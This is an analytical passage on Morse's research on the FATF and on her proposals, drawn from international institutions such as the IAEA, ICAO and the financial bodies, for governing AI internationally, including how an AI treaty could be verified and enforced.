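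Lawfare's review of the book praised Morse for testing different theories of how the FATF works. The bookseller Fishpond quotes the journal *International Affairs* calling it "thought-provoking", though booksellers choose the most favourable lines. The book was shortlisted for a British International Studies Association book prize. The replication is a more demanding test than the reviews or the shortlisting, and it supports the book's claim about laws better than its claim about banks.

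### Who pays for the list

Morse acknowledges that the system does harm. International banks keep accounts for one another, called correspondent accounts, so that customers can send money to countries where their own bank has no branch. The number of these arrangements has fallen sharply over the past decade. In the UCLA talk, Morse said that Caribbean countries that once had four or five international banks had only one left, which can then charge more. For a while, no bank was willing to serve Vanuatu or Nauru. Other rules, including the Basel III banking standards, contributed to the decline, so it is uncertain how much of it the FATF caused.

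Listing may also reduce trade. An exporter in a poor country often needs a letter of credit, in which the buyer's bank guarantees payment. This usually requires a link between banks in the two countries. In her draft paper *International Financial Regulation and Disruptions to International Trade* (2019), Morse estimated that a country's exports were 53% lower a year after listing than those of unlisted countries in its region. The effect appeared only where contracts were risky and a bank's guarantee mattered most.

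It is believable that listing reduces a country's exports, but not that it halves them. According to the draft, bank trade finance supports about a third of world trade. Exporters in developing countries depend on it more than others do, but to halve a country's exports, listing would have to cut off nearly all of this finance and reduce other exports too. Few listed countries can have had a loss close to that size without it being obvious in every other measure.

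The FATF has urged banks to judge clients individually instead of abandoning whole countries. Banks answer that these clients already earned them little and are now too risky. Morse argues that those who rely on markets to punish a country can't control how severe the punishment is or when it ends. Lagarda and Verastegui found an incomplete recovery after delisting, which fits her argument well.

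Even if banks behaved better, the burden would still be unfair. A small country with little financial crime, such as Fiji, might reasonably ask why it must adopt elaborate laws that a group of larger economies wrote. Morse raises this objection but doesn't take a side on whether the FATF lists too many countries. She says there isn't enough research to weigh security against development.

No one knows how much crime the laws prevent, which makes their benefits harder to weigh. Morse finds that countries have fewer and less deadly terrorist attacks after adopting strong financing laws, but says this is only a correlation, since a government worried about terrorism probably takes many other measures at the same time. There is hardly any good data on money laundering. Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) cite estimates that authorities intercept or seize between 0.1% and 1.1% of illicit funds, while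 complying with the rules costs $200–400 billion a year.

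## How did Morse come to work on AI governance, and what does Morse argue?

Morse came to AI governance as a specialist in other international institutions. In 2023, people who wanted international rules for AI kept proposing bodies modelled on the ones that oversee nuclear power, aviation and finance. Microsoft found experts on those existing bodies through its own research and colleagues' referrals, and that October it hosted Morse and other experts for a day-long workshop at its campus in Redmond, Washington.

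Her chapter appeared in May 2024 in the book that followed. The same month, she spoke at a related dinner in Seoul during the AI Global Forum, which ran alongside the second international AI summit, and she observed the forum for research. Morse's 2024 CV lists "ongoing engagement with Microsoft" on AI under consulting and public service, so the company may or may not have paid her.

Morse then spent January to July 2025 as a visiting fellow at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford. She came through the Oxford Martin School's visiting fellow scheme, according to the initiative's *Welcome to the AIGI Year-End Newsletter* (2024). The scheme's other fellows that year included Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind and Henry de Zoete, a former AI adviser to the British prime minister. The public accounts don't name anyone who invited her.

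The Council on Foreign Relations helped pay for the stay by giving Morse its Belfer fellowship, which UC Santa Barbara says was "to support her time in Oxford". The fellowship currently pays $120,000 for a full year and proportionally less for a shorter stay, according to the Council's *Robert A. Belfer International Affairs Fellowship in European Security*. The Council helps fellows find a European host, but the host decides whether to take them. The fellowship is meant for learning new skills or starting new research, so it suited a scholar of financial regulation who was moving into AI. Morse is now a non-resident fellow at the Initiative.

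### Microsoft's interest

Microsoft sells AI and the computing power to run it, so it has a stake in how governments regulate both. In its own part of the book, Microsoft asks for compatible national rules, which would make it easier to sell the same product in many countries. It also promotes its data centres and training programmes.

Morse's chapter doesn't read as advocacy for any of this, and its main arguments come from her earlier work. Microsoft's influence is more likely to show in the choice of cases. The company picked institutions that help an industry or a science work across borders, and none that mainly ban a technology, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. Morse also addresses her advice to governments and says little about the companies that build AI.

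### The institutions Morse compares

The chapter compares bodies for aviation (ICAO), nuclear energy (the IAEA), particle physics (CERN), climate science (the IPCC) and finance (the FATF, the Basel Committee and the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created after the 2008 crisis). Morse judges them by Keohane's three functions: supplying information, increasing the consequences of breaking rules, and making cooperation easier.

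Each design has a weakness. CERN and the IPCC produce knowledge, but no government has to act on it. Wide participation makes a body's conclusions more legitimate but slows the body down. A permanent secretariat builds up expertise, but its officials may extend their authority in ways that governments didn't expect. In the financial bodies, officials assess one another's countries and get to know their counterparts, but the networks they form can concentrate knowledge in rich countries.

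The IAEA has the strongest powers, and Morse explains them as part of a bargain. States founded it in 1957, and its inspections became mandatory for countries without nuclear weapons that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. Inspectors audit a country's nuclear material, visit its sites, watch them by remote video and analyse samples. In return, governments got access to nuclear technology and help with planning their energy supply and running reactors safely. Agreement between the superpowers helped, as did the fact that treaties were then the normal way to cooperate.

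Even so, the IAEA depends on others to punish violations. In 1993, after North Korea refused a special inspection, the agency referred the case to the UN Security Council, which called on North Korea to comply but imposed no serious penalty for years. Morse dates the first sanctions to 1996, which is probably a misprint, because the Council imposed them in 2006, the year of North Korea's first nuclear test.

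### Five lessons for AI

Morse's first lesson is that governments should decide which problem they want to solve before they design an institution. If they don't agree that AI is dangerous, they may need something like the IPCC to establish the facts. If the risks are clear and good practice can prevent them, a standard-setter like the Basel Committee might be enough. If governments expect some countries to ignore the standards, the FATF or ICAO is the better model, because outsiders punish countries that fall short.

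This is a useful way to sort the proposals, but the first branch has two problems. The IPCC has taken five years or more over each major assessment since its first report in 1990, but Morse says that AI is developing so fast that governments need to act quickly. Governments can also disagree for reasons other than ignorance. A government whose companies lead in AI may understand a risk and still play it down, and another scientific report won't change its interests. Morse partly allows for this by suggesting that governments could set up several bodies at once, one to assess risks and others to set standards or share technology.

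She also advises starting small, since most international organizations gain authority over time. Governments could begin where they largely agree, for example on preventing the use of AI to make biological weapons, and leave military AI until later. They don't need to agree on definitions first. Countries have negotiated 13 agreements against particular kinds of terrorism without agreeing on what terrorism is, and after September 11 the Security Council required every state to pass laws against it without defining it. The General Assembly has worked on a comprehensive convention on terrorism for more than 20 years without finishing it.

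The terrorism example has a drawback that Morse doesn't mention. Without a shared definition, each government decides whom to call a terrorist, and some have used terrorism laws against political opponents. An AI agreement that left "unsafe" undefined would give governments similar freedom.

Two other lessons come from her work on informal IOs. The first is that a body without legal authority can still be effective. The FATF has spread its recommendations to about 200 economies, while the Security Council can authorise war but rarely does. The second is that a new AI body would join more than 400 existing IOs, some of which would resist it. Its founders could also use existing IOs, as states did when they wrote FATF recommendations into Security Council resolutions.

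### Who will lead?

The remaining lesson is that strong institutions need powerful countries behind them. Morse links the success of the IAEA, ICAO and the FATF directly to support from countries like the United States. She thinks whoever moves first on AI will have lasting influence, because it is easier to shape new norms than to overturn old ones.

When she wrote this, the United States had an executive order on AI safety and had agreed with Britain to work together on testing models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the next month both countries declined to sign the declaration of the AI summit in Paris.

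More recently, the United States has acted alone or dealt directly with China. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026). Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen the same month. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026) that no written statement from the talks included this. If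 the agreement is real, the two governments have started with the subject that Morse advised leaving until later.

Britain is now trying to lead. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use the country's 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The Prime Minister's Office set out the plan in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (November 2026). The G20 includes the United States and China, so Britain can put the proposal to both. But Britain lacks the market power that Morse thinks a leader needs to enforce standards.

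The AI summits, hosted in turn by Britain, South Korea, France and India, are an example of how far governments can get without a dominant sponsor. In February 2025, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al. 2025) recommended giving the summits a small permanent staff and two tracks. A core group of leading AI countries, joined by the main companies, would discuss the most advanced systems, while a wider group would discuss AI in the public interest. Morse was one of 30 authors, and the memo says they don't all agree with every recommendation.

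Morse was also the fifth of 14 authors on a July 2026 update, *The Future of the AI Summit Series*. By then the summits had grown and had hosts lined up through 2028, and the UN had started its own Global Dialogue on AI Governance. But the summits still had only an ad hoc secretariat, and each host still set the agenda. Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) think these arrangements limit the summits' long-term effect on policy. So the series has grown without gaining the authority that Morse says most IOs acquire over time, although three years is early to judge.

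All this fits her view that a strong institution needs a strong sponsor, but it doesn't show that the sponsor must be the United States. The chapter doesn't show this either, because it doesn't compare the successes it attributes to American support with cases that lacked that support. The land-mine treaty, which Morse discusses in her work with Keohane, shows that governments can write demanding rules without the United States, but also that doing so has limits, since the United States has never joined.

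### How useful are the analogies?

By 2025 Morse was putting more weight on the limits of historical comparisons, which she discussed in a talk at Oxford on 30 April (the recording's page is dated 1 May). According to the Oxford Martin School's abstract, analogies give policymakers an easy template, but each institution grew out of particular political opportunities and constraints, many of which "map uneasily onto the challenge of AI". The talk was to offer a framework for deciding if, when and how to borrow from the past, but the abstract doesn't describe it.

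Two months later, Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, went further and rejected the most popular comparison, between AI and nuclear technology. They argue that AI is a general-purpose technology, while nuclear technology's most important political use is in weapons. AI also has no ingredient as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium. The advantage from AI grows gradually with performance, whereas a country either has nuclear weapons or doesn't.

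The argument about ingredients matters most for Morse's account of the IAEA. If governments accepted inspectors to get technology they couldn't get elsewhere, the same bargain for AI would require something that suppliers can withhold. Advanced chips are the obvious candidate, because a few companies dominate their design and production. Horowitz and Kahn reply that smugglers have moved large numbers of these chips into China, that Chinese firms will probably catch up, and that better algorithms reduce the need for them.

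Control over chips is incomplete and may be temporary, but even a temporary advantage can be useful in bargaining. The greater obstacle may be that the United States is using chips to hold China back, while the nuclear bargain offered technology to countries that accepted inspection.

The third argument is weaker because it depends on a forecast about AI. Horowitz and Kahn concede that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could give whoever builds it first a lasting advantage, but they set this aside because they consider the idea unproven. They would rather adapt existing bodies, and one of their preferred models is ICAO, which is also on Morse's list.

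Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The works cover the early years of a new technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Most of those that discuss an "IAEA for AI" stress its limits, because software is harder to monitor than uranium, private companies do much of the research, and governments don't share the sense of danger that followed Hiroshima.

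Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. It provides concepts such as deterrence, and it makes radical proposals easier to imagine, because governments seriously discussed international control of atomic energy in the 1940s. It also provides examples of mistakes to avoid. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for such control, because the plan seemed designed to preserve American dominance. An AI agreement that locked in one country's lead could fail for the same reason.

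This is a good answer to people who dismiss the analogy just because AI isn't a bomb. But Hatz included only works that engage closely with nuclear history and make recommendations for AI, so most of their authors presumably already thought the comparison worthwhile. The review is better evidence of how scholars use the analogy than of whether it leads to good policy.

### Could governments check an AI agreement?

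One of the works Hatz reviewed suggests that inspectors could check an AI treaty by concentrating on chips. In July 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues published a much longer study of the idea, *Verification for International AI Governance*. They asked which AI agreements states could verify, meaning that each state could find out whether the others were complying. Morse is 14th of the 27 authors, listed roughly in order of contribution. The report doesn't identify which parts are hers, and it includes a warning that the authors don't all agree with every claim.

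Governments may reject an agreement they would otherwise want if they can't tell whether the other side is cheating. New ways of verifying missiles, for example, helped make possible the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles.

Harack and colleagues deliberately make the problem hard. They assume that developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors can't watch only the largest sites. They also assume that better algorithms may quickly make a given amount of computing power more capable, and that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, which treaties may have to cover without exposing the secrets.

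They then examine five families of agreement. States could transfer knowledge, transfer resources such as chips, pool resources, prepare for emergencies, or regulate AI under shared rules. They rate an example of each, with separate ratings for regulating data centres and weapons:

| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
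| Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies in computer systems | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The most important result is that states could eventually verify compliance with rules for data centres without speculative technology. They would focus on chips, which are easier to control than data or algorithms because they are physical objects. In one scheme, states would install special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and build another data centre that both sides had checked. That centre could run tests on sensitive information without revealing the information to either side. Satellite images and intelligence could help states judge how many chips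 and how much electricity a rival was using.

Weapons are much harder. They move around, and no army wants a rival to examine how its weapons work.

The pessimistic assumptions are about how hard checking would be. The "yes" for data centres also depends on governments making a large political concession by spending years building the system and letting rivals help verify sensitive facilities. Morse's account of the IAEA suggests they would want something valuable in return. Verification also wouldn't settle every dispute. In her experiments with Pratt, evidence worked much better against denials than against reinterpretations of the law, and a government caught running a forbidden computation could argue that the treaty didn't cover it.

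### Would markets punish countries that break AI rules?

Morse suggests the FATF as a model for AI if some countries are likely to ignore the standards, but she doesn't work out in the chapter who would punish them. One can infer from her conditions for market enforcement that an international organisation must be a credible judge of what countries do, the countries must need something the market supplies, and the companies involved must have their own reasons to penalise countries that don't comply.

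A credible judge may be easier to create than the verification report implies. The FATF mostly grades countries' laws and institutions, without tracing every illegal payment. Long before anyone can verify secret computations, an AI body could similarly check whether a country requires safety tests and has a regulator able to enforce them. But a country with good laws could still have unsafe AI, just as it could still have dirty money.

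Companies that rent out computing power are the best placed to act like banks. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative has compared their possible role in regulation to the role of financial institutions. These providers can see who their customers are and can cut them off. But banks risk fines for keeping the wrong clients and often lose little by dropping them, while a cloud company that turned away a large AI developer would lose a lot of money and might face no penalty for keeping the contract. Microsoft's book mentions a US proposal to make computing providers verify their customers' identities, which would be a first step. Microsoft, which published Morse's chapter, is one of these providers and would have to help enforce any such system.

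Dependence on the market is the bigger problem. A small country that rents all its computing power from abroad would have good reason to avoid being listed. The United States and China have much less to fear, and their compliance matters most for the riskiest systems. A list could put the most pressure on countries that pose little danger, and critics make the same complaint about the FATF. Companies could also evade an AI list more easily. Most international payments must go through a bank, but once a developer has released a model for download, anyone can copy and run it on their own machines.

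Researchers still dispute whether banks punish listed countries at all, so the evidence from finance is another reason for caution. Fear of being listed might be enough to make governments change some laws, but they have not yet seen an AI list hurt anyone.

The aviation model looks more promising. Governments with large markets could refuse AI products from countries whose safety oversight fails an international standard, much as the United States and the European Union restrict flights. This would put pressure on countries that don't need foreign computing power but whose companies want foreign customers. But it would require at least one government with a very large market to risk a trade dispute over AI safety, and China or the United States could retaliate in ways that a small country with a failing airline regulator can't.
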